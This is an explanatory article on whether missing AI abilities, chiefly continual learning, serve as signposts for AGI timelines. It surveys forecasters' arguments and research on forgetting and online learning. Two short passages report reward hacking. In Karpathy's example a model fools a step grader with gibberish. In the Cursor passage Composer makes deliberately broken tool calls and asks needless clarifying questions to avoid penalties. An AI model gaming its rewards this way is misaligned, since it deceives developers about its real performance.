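# Missing-capability milestones as signposts for AI timelines: continual learning, memory, sample efficiency, novel problem solving and scientific discovery

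## What is a missing-capability milestone?

A missing-capability milestone is an ability that some forecasters think current AI systems lack, and whose appearance would give those forecasters a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. Learning on the job is the best-known candidate. Others are long-term memory, learning from little data, solving unfamiliar problems, and making scientific discoveries without human help. The idea is part of the debate over AI timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. A careful timeline is a probability distribution over many years, but in conversation people usually give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening.

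### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the term in 2016 to explain which AI work it would fund, but found that most people took it to mean something far smaller. To clarify the scale, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

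Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes this kind of capability from transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. Either could come without the other. High prices or regulation might limit AGI's impact for years, and a narrower system might transform the economy without matching people at everything. The two concepts are closer in Holden Karnofsky's more detailed definition for Open Philanthropy, which counts AI as transformative if, among other possibilities, it can fill every necessary role of human scientists, unaided, in developing the technology that brings about the transformation. Autonomous discovery is then part of the definition of transformative AI, rather than only a sign that it is near.

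AGI has no agreed definition, so anyone who forecasts "AGI by 2030" has to specify which definition they mean. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The paper's own approach splits general intelligence into ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and problem solving, and compares a system with a sample of adults on each. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had announced AGI's arrival in 2023, and that OpenAI said AGI might have arrived or be imminent when it released its Astra model in September 2026. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent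 system should not need to consume the entire internet.

### From a gap to a signpost

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that should change a forecast. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, defined it more precisely as an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption. Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of someone who plans to eat on a restaurant's patio on Friday, which assumes warm, dry weather. A forecast on Friday morning of rain that evening is the signpost, and a reason to move indoors. Similarly, someone with long timelines may assume that AI systems will lack some ability for another decade, and seeing a system with that ability should change their forecast.

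Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, based his forecast partly on a missing capability. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for him. They were "5/10" at it, and he couldn't get them to improve over the months as his human editors had. This lengthened his timeline, though he would shorten it if models gained the ability to learn on the job. He thought that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models once that happened.

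The step from "systems lack X" to "if X appears, expect AGI sooner" assumes that X is necessary for transformative AI (or for AGI, if that is the forecast's target) and that X is among the last obstacles. Dewar would call both assumptions "load-bearing", since the conclusion fails if either is false.

A missing capability may not be necessary, because AI systems may be able to reach the same outcome another way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, agreed that learning on the job would be very useful. But he expected AI systems to fully automate AI research before they matched the best human learners, because developers could compensate with huge amounts of computing power, purpose-built practice tasks and the ability to train a model once and deploy many copies. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went further and said that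 models stuck at roughly their current level, with no continual learning, would still have a transformational impact.

The other premise fails if many obstacles remain. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It argues that the time to AGI depends on how long each of them takes to solve. If that is right, AGI arrives only when the last of the six is solved, and solving continual learning brings that date forward only to the extent that leaving it unsolved would have delayed the rest.

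Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs two things, X and Y, gives each an even chance of arriving by 2032, and treats them as independent. The chance of having both by then is 25%. If X arrives tomorrow, the chance rises to 50%, which is a real change but hardly an announcement that AGI is here. If Y had only a 10% chance, the same news would move the forecast from 5% to 10%. And if X was never needed, the right forecast was Y's chance all along and the news should not move it. (In practice X and Y are unlikely to be independent. Research that delivers one may well help with the other, and then the news about X is worth somewhat more.)

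A missing capability may also arrive as a result of faster AI progress, rather than as a cause of it. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, told Patel that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about continual learning, which he gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to become superhuman programmers first, which would speed up research, and the faster research would then produce continual learning. If he is right, continual learning would be a late signpost, showing that the acceleration had already begun.

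### How a current model learns

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar and a good deal about the world by training this way on a large part of the internet.

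Developers then train the model further. One method uses people's ratings of its answers. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives the model tasks whose answers a computer can check and strengthens whatever led to success. The task might be a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass tests. A supply chain of companies now builds practice environments of this type, for tasks such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats that industry as evidence for the gap, since human workers do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might need.

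A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a user who praises or corrects a chatbot doesn't change them. Transformer, an AI news outlet, gives two reasons why developers keep them fixed. Malicious users could teach a self-updating model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably damage it through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites the weights that held earlier abilities. For modest updates, developers can limit forgetting by mixing old material in with the new, or by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

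Yet models do adapt within a conversation. When Patel wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. This is in-context learning, in which the model adjusts to information in its current input while its weights stay the same. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. Opinions differ on how deep such learning goes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that it probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changes to the weights could form new ones.

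The input also has a size limit, called the context window. Docker's developer guide *Managing Context & Compaction* defines it as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can read per request. Instructions, tool descriptions and the full conversation history all count towards it. The largest windows hold one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels, but long jobs overflow even these. The usual solution is compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that this replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary the model writes. The model can then continue working, but without whatever the summary left out. Patel complained that after compaction, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would often undo a hard-won improvement because it no longer had the reason for it.

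The software that calls the model, runs its tools, triggers the compaction and saves any notes is called the harness, or scaffold. It usually provides a chatbot's "memory" too, by storing text about the user in a database and putting some of it back into the context window later. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an AI agent means testing the model and the harness together. People disagree about whether an ability that the harness supplies should count.

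### Five abilities and one new employee

Continual learning means making lasting improvements from a stream of new experience without losing earlier abilities. In the classic experiment, researchers train a model on one group of tasks, then on a second and a third, and check whether it can still do the first.

Persistent memory is information that a system keeps and can use across separate sessions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored the models of its time on ten abilities. It gave them close to 0% for long-term memory storage and argued that very large context windows were compensating for this weakness.

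Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It matters most where feedback is rare, because the learner then has to learn a lot from each piece.

Novel problem solving means solving problems unlike those seen in training. It is hard to test because few tasks are truly new to a model trained on most of the public internet.

An autonomous discovery is a new and significant finding for which an AI system did the essential steps, including those usually left to people. Choosing the question is often one of those steps, so answering a question that a person chose may not qualify.

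People often use the five capabilities together at work, as a bookkeeper might in her first month at a firm that imports furniture. On day one a colleague mentions that a Danish supplier sends every invoice twice, and when the duplicate arrives on the twentieth she throws it out. That is persistent memory, though a written note would have worked as well. Her manager returns two of her reports with hardly a comment, and the third is how he wants it, which shows sample efficiency. By the fourth week she closes the accounts in half the time and still knows double-entry bookkeeping, which is continual learning. Then customs officers hold a container under a rule nobody at the firm has met before, and working out what to do requires novel problem solving. While handling this, she notices without being asked that damage claims cluster in shipments from one port. She suspects damp, puts humidity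 sensors in the next few containers and turns out to be right. This is discovery on a very small scale, though a "significant" discovery would normally have to matter outside one firm.

Losing any one of these abilities weakens others. If the employee forgot each day's work overnight, she could not improve from week to week, and if she needed two thousand rejected reports to learn each lesson, she would lose the job before learning one. But a system can still have one of these abilities without another. A talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, pointed out that remembering a fact does not necessarily demonstrate learning that improves later performance. Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning from memory by how each fails. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction has failed at learning, while one that takes in the correction and later loses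 it has failed at memory. The distinction matters for testing because an AI system with well-kept notes would catch the duplicate invoice but might still hand in the same unsatisfactory report every month.

### Making a milestone testable

Operationalizing a milestone means restating it precisely enough that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it has happened. This requires a task, a threshold for success, a list of permitted aids, a comparison group, and a judge. Few published milestones have all five. The table compares Patel's example of learning on the job, an AI video editor, with the question *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. LMArena is a public ranking of chatbots.

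| | Patel's video editor | Manifold's question |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Six months of editing for one channel | None; a model ranked in LMArena's top ten must offer a certain feature to the public |
| Threshold | As much usable understanding of the channel and its audience as a person would have | Weights that update automatically, during or after sessions, and build on earlier updates |
| Permitted aids | Unstated | No credit for retrieved documents, long context windows or stored notes |
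| Comparison group | A human editor in the same job | None for the learning; other models for the ranking |
| Judge | Unstated, presumably the employer | The question's author |

The two milestones leave different things unspecified. Patel describes what the editor must be able to do, but not whether it may rely on written notes. The Manifold question specifies the mechanism, but not how much the model must learn. A model in LMArena's top ten whose weights updated after every session, each time building on the last, could satisfy it while learning almost nothing useful. The question's author clarified the mechanism in January 2026, after noticing that Google already let customers train add-ons to its Gemini models, and tightened the rules to exclude this. Another Manifold market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, defines the breakthrough as models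 that learn better from their *context*, which the first question excludes, so the same system could resolve one question yes and the other no.

A threshold needs a required success rate. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on single attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time, and an employer would care about the lower figure. The choice of comparison group can affect whether a system meets the threshold just as much. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. That group is sensible for measuring general intelligence but would be of little use to Patel, because a system could edit video better than most adults and still be worse than anyone he would hire.

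Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts that were unambiguous and did not stem from a deliberate attempt to mislead. The obvious worry is a company judging its own model. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test questions and an outside audit. Anthropic's rule of thumb for avoiding ambiguity is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict. An item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* was ambiguous. It called for "a significant advance in continual learning", which its author explained as remembering facts or skills over a long period "like a human". When someone offered a new benchmark as evidence, a trader asked how high the scores would have to be.

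## Who argues that current AI systems lack something essential, and on what grounds?

Much of the argument about missing capabilities took shape in 2025, in blog posts and long podcast interviews. The skeptics agreed that the language models of the time were impressive but disagreed about what was missing. They were also forecasting different things, which are easy to confuse. For example, AGI could be ten years away even if useful AI workers arrive next year.

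### Coaching an editing assistant

In June 2025 Patel published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which grew out of his failed attempts to coach models as editing assistants. He thought a model might start out better than an average person at many tasks. But his human editors had become very good by noticing small things themselves and thinking hard about what his audience liked, while with a model he could only keep rewriting its instructions.

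Patel illustrated why better instructions would not be enough by imagining a saxophone teacher who gives each student only one attempt. At the first student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The second student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel thought no child would learn this way, however good the notes became, because learning an instrument means blowing into it, listening and adjusting. A model that begins every session with the same weights and a written prompt is in the second student's position.

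He did not think reinforcement learning solved the problem either, since his editors had never needed a practice environment built for each part of their job. A smarter model might one day turn a user's comments into practice problems for itself, but he thought this sounded really hard and doubted it would work for every kind of task and feedback.

Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by 2032, and that by 2028 it could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on various websites, email people for missing invoices and file the form. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect this by the end of 2026. Patel doubted it, partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which would slow training. He also argued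 that there was no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the internet's text, and that ideas that look simple in hindsight can take years to get working. He thought the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, showed this.

The tax forecast is about a useful agent, which could finish the job without learning Patel's preferences. The 2032 forecast is much closer to AGI, since it covers all white-collar work. Patel expected AIs that learn continually to pool what their copies had learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He expected some warning, because labs have reasons to release new features quickly and would release a "broken early version" of continual learning first.

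In his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz agreed that continual learning was unsolved, but thought much of Patel's trouble was a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel had not yet found the right way to use the tools. If a few rewritten paragraphs taught a model his style, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. If a summary dropped the reason for a code improvement, he could put the reason in a comment in the code. Mowshowitz also argued that a model's user has options that the teacher in Patel's saxophone analogy lacks. The user can supply enormous amounts of notes, build new tools, and send in the same student, in exactly the same mental state, as many times as necessary.

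Mowshowitz also thought people forget how much it costs to train a human. In many jobs a new employee is not profitable for years, and hardly any company had put that kind of effort into training an AI system for one job. He argued that most tax work breaks down into small steps that someone can check, and that the human standard is not very high. His own accountants, at a prestigious firm, once forgot to include city tax. He was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates.

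He had not tested most of these remedies, though, and said he didn't know yet whether the code comments worked. Patel had already tried the simplest one. He told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that October that he had put plenty of good examples in the context, and that their friend Andy Matuschak had gone further in trying to get models to write good flashcards. Matuschak used examples, retrieval and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), and was never satisfied with the cards. Two demanding users' experiences with the models of 2025 don't prove much, but they suggest that the problem was more than carelessness.

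Greenblatt, commenting under Patel's essay, replied that the gaps are only of degree and that no essential ingredient is missing. His best guess was that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. He wrote that AI systems judged their own work less reliably than people and learned less from each experience, but were improving at both. He thought simple fine-tuning plus a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, though nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature. For most useful tasks, he thought the limit was something other than learning. The programming agents of mid-2025 could not match a person who had three hours, typically because they were bad at acting on their own or were confused.

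By November 2025, Patel had a tool that reworded podcast transcripts to read like essays, and he credited the data company Labelbox with helping him generate the data it needed. He wrote this in an advertisement for Labelbox, a sponsor of his podcast, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Greenblatt was right that extra training could fix that task. It also fits Patel's complaint, because he had never needed a data company's help to train a human editor.

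Greenblatt's arithmetic suggests that full human-level learning is a very demanding milestone. He put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is over three thousand lifetimes' worth. If an AI system learned as efficiently as the best people while using about as much computation as a brain, existing computers could make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. He therefore expected AI learning to remain less efficient, or to require much more computation, for some time. Forecasters who wait for full human-level learning before shortening their timelines may be waiting too long.

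### What the labs pay for

Patel's next argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, concerned the money that AI companies were spending on practice environments. He thought that either the models would soon learn on the job, which would make the spending pointless, or they wouldn't, in which case AGI was not imminent.

Patel illustrated the difference with a conversation he had heard at dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed why the biologist was valuable, which was that her lab did not have to build one training pipeline for the way it prepared slides and then another for the next small task. Similarly, he noted that people can learn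 to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, and concluded that the hardware was good enough and the missing part was a learning algorithm.

One objection is that it is cheaper to teach a model a skill once than to have each copy learn it for each customer. Patel accepted this for common tools such as web browsers, but thought that most jobs also depend on skills particular to one company. Another objection is that labs only need narrow training to build an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make a better learner. Patel found this "super implausible" because people had been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he didn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would find it. He also argued that a lab with that plan would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

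Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quoted, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same spending. The billions of dollars that labs were paying doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers moved him only "slightly" towards longer timelines.

The labs' spending on teaching models specific skills, such as using Excel, seems to be good evidence that they did not expect a humanlike learner within months, but weak evidence about 2030. A company that expects such a learner in three years still has to sell products until then, and will lose customers if its rivals' models can use Excel and its own can't. Patel himself expected AGI, by which he meant something that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in the next decade or two. He thought labs would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might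 take another five to ten years. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which labs were still improving.

Within a year, Patel had come to think that AI could automate AI research, and largely for that reason he expected superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). His view of what the models lacked changed much less than the forecast he had once based on it. He still thought they lacked basic learning abilities, and wrote of GPT-6, OpenAI's latest system, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor" (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

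### Poor generalization

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is more basic than memory or feedback. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases that differ from the ones they learned it on.

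Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that out, it apologizes again and brings back the first. One possible explanation is that developers want their next model to get good test scores, so they take inspiration from the tests when choosing tasks for reinforcement learning. If the model also generalizes poorly, its scores will improve much more than its usefulness.

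Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for only 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models were like the first student, only more so. The analogy makes his idea clear, but it relies on an intuition about people, and he did not measure how well any model's skills transfer between tasks.

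Evolution might explain some of the human advantage. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which were useful to our ancestors for many millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are recent, which suggested to him that people have a better way of learning. Part of that better way may be what researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A teenager learning to drive can tell how badly she is driving without anyone giving her a score, and is ready for the road after about ten hours. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives any score.

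Sutskever expected value functions to make training faster but not to make new things possible, so he did not think they were the whole answer. He had views on the deeper principle but said circumstances made them hard to discuss, so outsiders have a plausible observation but no full explanation to examine. He also has a financial interest in the conclusion, as his company had raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach from its competitors.

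Sutskever forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person, and therefore to become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", though he thought companies using them could still earn a "stupendous revenue". He also objected to the usual idea of AGI as a finished system that can already do every job, because people lack most knowledge and learn what they need. The superintelligence he envisioned would start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In his view, then, learning on the job is a large part of the goal itself, as well as a sign that the goal is near.

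### A decade of agents

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave the best-known estimate of ten years. Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025) is headlined "AGI is still a decade away", but Karpathy's first answer was about agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and he thought it would take a decade to build agents that could replace an employee or an intern. He said the systems of the time were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly or handle enough kinds of input besides text, and did not remember what people told them. When Patel asked why ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said it was intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and a decade felt like the average.

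He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small imitation of ChatGPT, and coding models had been of little help. For example, he had written his own routine to keep eight processors in step during training. The models kept trying to replace it with the standard routine, apparently because that one was so common in their training data. He concluded that they were not very good at writing code nobody had written before. AI research needs new code, so this was one reason for his longer timelines.

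Karpathy also thought reinforcement learning was a poor way to learn. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer in three. Training then strengthens every step in those three attempts, including any wrong turns. A person would look back and work out which parts had helped. Labs have tried using a second model to grade individual steps, but the model in training learns to fool the grader. He recalled one that suddenly got perfect marks for solutions that started sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".

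He expected the remedy to take "three or four or five more" major changes to training methods. Transformer later reported this as the number of big papers still needed to reach continual learning, but in the interview he was talking about reinforcement learning and ways for models to review their own work.

On continual learning, he compared the context window to what a person accumulates during a day. He suggested that sleep transfers some of this into the brain's equivalent of weights, and that language models have no such stage. A model might review what had happened, write its own practice material and train a small set of weights for each user. But a model's output is less varied than it looks, and a model that trains on too much of its own writing gets worse. As an example of the lack of variety, he said that ChatGPT has about three jokes.

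Karpathy defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He noted that most people now leave out physical work, which by his rough guess narrows the definition to 10% or 20% of the economy. He also did not expect AGI to speed up economic growth, which he thought would stay at around 2% a year. Many people with short timelines expect growth to accelerate sharply, so they would disagree with him about the consequences of AGI even if they agreed on the date.

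When the interview came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that agents that learn continually and replace people were definitely not arriving in 2025, but that coding agents that were really good at using tools were already here. Karpathy soon became much more positive about coding agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

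This weakens one of the reasons he gave in October, that models performed poorly on his own code. It affects his point about memory less, because an agent can complete a long programming task and still retain nothing from it a week later, which would be a serious fault in an employee.

### Long lists and short timelines

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also lists abilities that current systems lack, but he said in a January 2025 interview that AGI was probably three to five years away. The missing abilities he named were reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means dividing a large goal into smaller ones and those into steps. He added that models were strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others, whereas AGI should be consistent across all cognitive tasks. He also said they could not come up with their own scientific hypotheses. A system could play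 Go at a world champion's level, but he asked whether one could have invented the game or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew.

Karpathy had a similar list and said ten years. Their estimates differ because they expect researchers to solve the problems at different speeds, and neither had much to go on besides experience. Some items can also drop off a list quickly. By June 2025 Patel, who was not optimistic about learning, wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were "actually reasoning". Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related point in a response to Patel's essay that Mowshowitz quoted. Buterin gave long timelines a high probability, but thought the lack of continual learning was the kind of limitation that holds until somebody discovers a trick that removes it.

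Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2025 that a solution might be close. According to Transformer, he said there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". He does not identify the evidence in the quoted remark, and he has a commercial reason to be optimistic, just as Sutskever has one to be pessimistic about other companies' methods. Douglas went further, predicting that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel was still not satisfied in late November 2026, when he made his remark about the video editor.

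People differ greatly on what would count as human-like continual learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that if labs kept scaling up their systems, they would get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a human-level learner would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn new material without overwriting the old. A system with a huge context window and good notes might meet Lambert's standard but not Liu's.

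None of the four main critics named a result that would overturn his forecast, so the last column of the table gives the closest statement each made.

| Person | Missing ability | Date of the claim | What might change his mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Learning on the job | June and December 2025 | Continual learning, which he expected to appear first in an early, broken form |
| Sutskever | Generalizing as reliably as people do | November 2025 | Nothing specific, though he said a lot depended on understanding reliable generalization |
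| Karpathy | Several, including continual learning and computer use | October 2025 | AI taking over about 80% of call-center work, if companies did not rehire people a year or two later |
| Hassabis | Reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency and invention | January 2025 | No stated condition; his benchmark for AGI was inventing something like Go or relativity |

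## What would count as learning on the job?

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said the rest of the field had become weird by expecting expertise from systems whose weights never change.

A system can also improve by keeping notes, as products with a memory feature do. But notes weren't enough for the saxophone students in Patel's analogy, and much of the research on continual learning tries to put experience into the weights instead, which is difficult.

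### How new training damages old skills

A learner needs plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain what it already knows. The two conflict in a neural network.

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a model on a new task makes it worse at an old one. For example, suppose a model predicts how many minutes it takes to pack a parcel. It has two weights, both starting at zero, and adds the first to its prediction if the parcel is heavy and the second if it is fragile. In task A, every parcel is both heavy and fragile and takes 4 minutes, so training raises the two weights equally until each is 2. In task B, the parcels are heavy but not fragile and take 3 minutes. Training raises the "heavy" weight to 3 but leaves the "fragile" weight at 2, because the model doesn't use it for these parcels. The model is now right about task B, but it predicts 3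 + 2 = 5 minutes for task A.

The model was big enough for both tasks, since weights of 3 and 1 would have given the right answer every time. But nothing in the data for task B pushed the "fragile" weight down to 1. Freezing the "heavy" weight would have protected task A but made task B impossible to learn. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them help with many tasks.

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on every task after each stage of training. Here are invented results for a model that learns to process invoices and then to answer customers' emails.

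| | Invoices | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% |
| After training on invoices | 80% | 25% |
| After training on emails | 55% | 75% |

Learning to answer emails cost the model 25 points on invoices, so its backward transfer is −25. Its forward transfer is +5, because learning about invoices raised its score on emails from 20% to 25% before it had trained on any. With more than two tasks, researchers take averages. If R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i, stage 0 is the original model, and there are K tasks, then:

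- backward transfer is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over tasks 1 to K − 1
- forward transfer is the average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over tasks 2 to K

A model's score can fall because it has stopped applying its knowledge properly to the task, even though it still has that knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this "spurious forgetting". Freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevents it. Other losses look more serious. In models with 1 to 7 billion weights, repeated fine-tuning damaged reasoning and reading comprehension, and the damage was greater in the larger models. Another group found that training on new tasks one after another also eroded safety training, so a company that taught a model its invoicing rules might make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

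It also helps to know how much of a loss comes from the order of training. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) arranges more than 1,300 skills from school curricula for children up to the age of ten into five stages. It compares a small model trained on the stages in order with another trained on all of them mixed together. The gap between the two models' results measures the loss due to training in sequence.

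Hou and colleagues sort the classical remedies into four families, all of which can be tried on the parcels. Replay mixes some heavy, fragile parcels into the training for task B. Regularization penalizes changes to weights that mattered for task A. Gradient-based methods use changes that don't affect the old answers, such as raising the weight on "heavy" and lowering the weight on "fragile" by the same amount, which never affects task A. Architecture-based methods give the new task its own weights.

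Replay works well for developers, who still have the old data. Hou and colleagues cite a recipe that mixed in a little of the original text and readjusted the speed of training. The recipe let models with up to 10 billion weights absorb large new collections of text with almost no loss. One employee's experience is much smaller and messier than those collections.

### Learning from millions of customers

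Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, already changes its models' weights in response to what customers do. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Patel wrote in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and always learns the same thing from them: which edits people accept. According to the podcast Latent Space, Cursor updates the model every two hours.

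*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes a similar system for Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns customers' reactions into rewards. A reinforcement learning course from Daily Dose of Data Science gives the examples of a customer keeping an edit or sending a dissatisfied reply. Cursor then adjusts all of Composer's weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing important has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the improved version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the customer's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

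Those gains are modest, and Composer exploited flaws in the feedback. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards. Even with accurate feedback, Jackson and colleagues found the signal so noisy that they needed large batches of data to make progress.

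Javed, Sutton's former student and now his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, counts Tab and Composer as real examples of continual learning but thinks the method is very inefficient. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Jackson and colleagues said they were exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. So far they had reported slight improvements to one model shared by all users, not an assistant that learns how Patel likes his videos.

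### Learning from one job

Patel's June essay explains why one customer's data is not enough. A person may learn plenty from a single session, but updating a model's weights takes far more examples. Practice can make up for the shortage when a task is, in his word, "grindable". For example, a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in identical containers, and the developer can see which attempts worked. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case this way, and the verdict may take months to arrive.

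Within a session, models learn from much less data than in training, but this takes an enormous amount of memory. In Patel's example, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, adds 320 kilobytes to its temporary memory for each token it reads. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text (70 billion 16-bit weights divided by 15 trillion tokens), about 35 million times less. Optimists reply that context windows keep growing, so if a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep all six months in its input. Patel doubts that this would scale, and he thinks compression is part of how people learn, because they keep the right intuitions and lose most of the details.

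On-policy self-distillation is one way to compress a session into the weights. Suppose a model has spent a week doing a firm's accounts and still has the whole week in its context. That version acts as the teacher, and the same model without the week's context is the student. The student attempts a real task, and for each token it writes, the training procedure adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as though it remembered the week.

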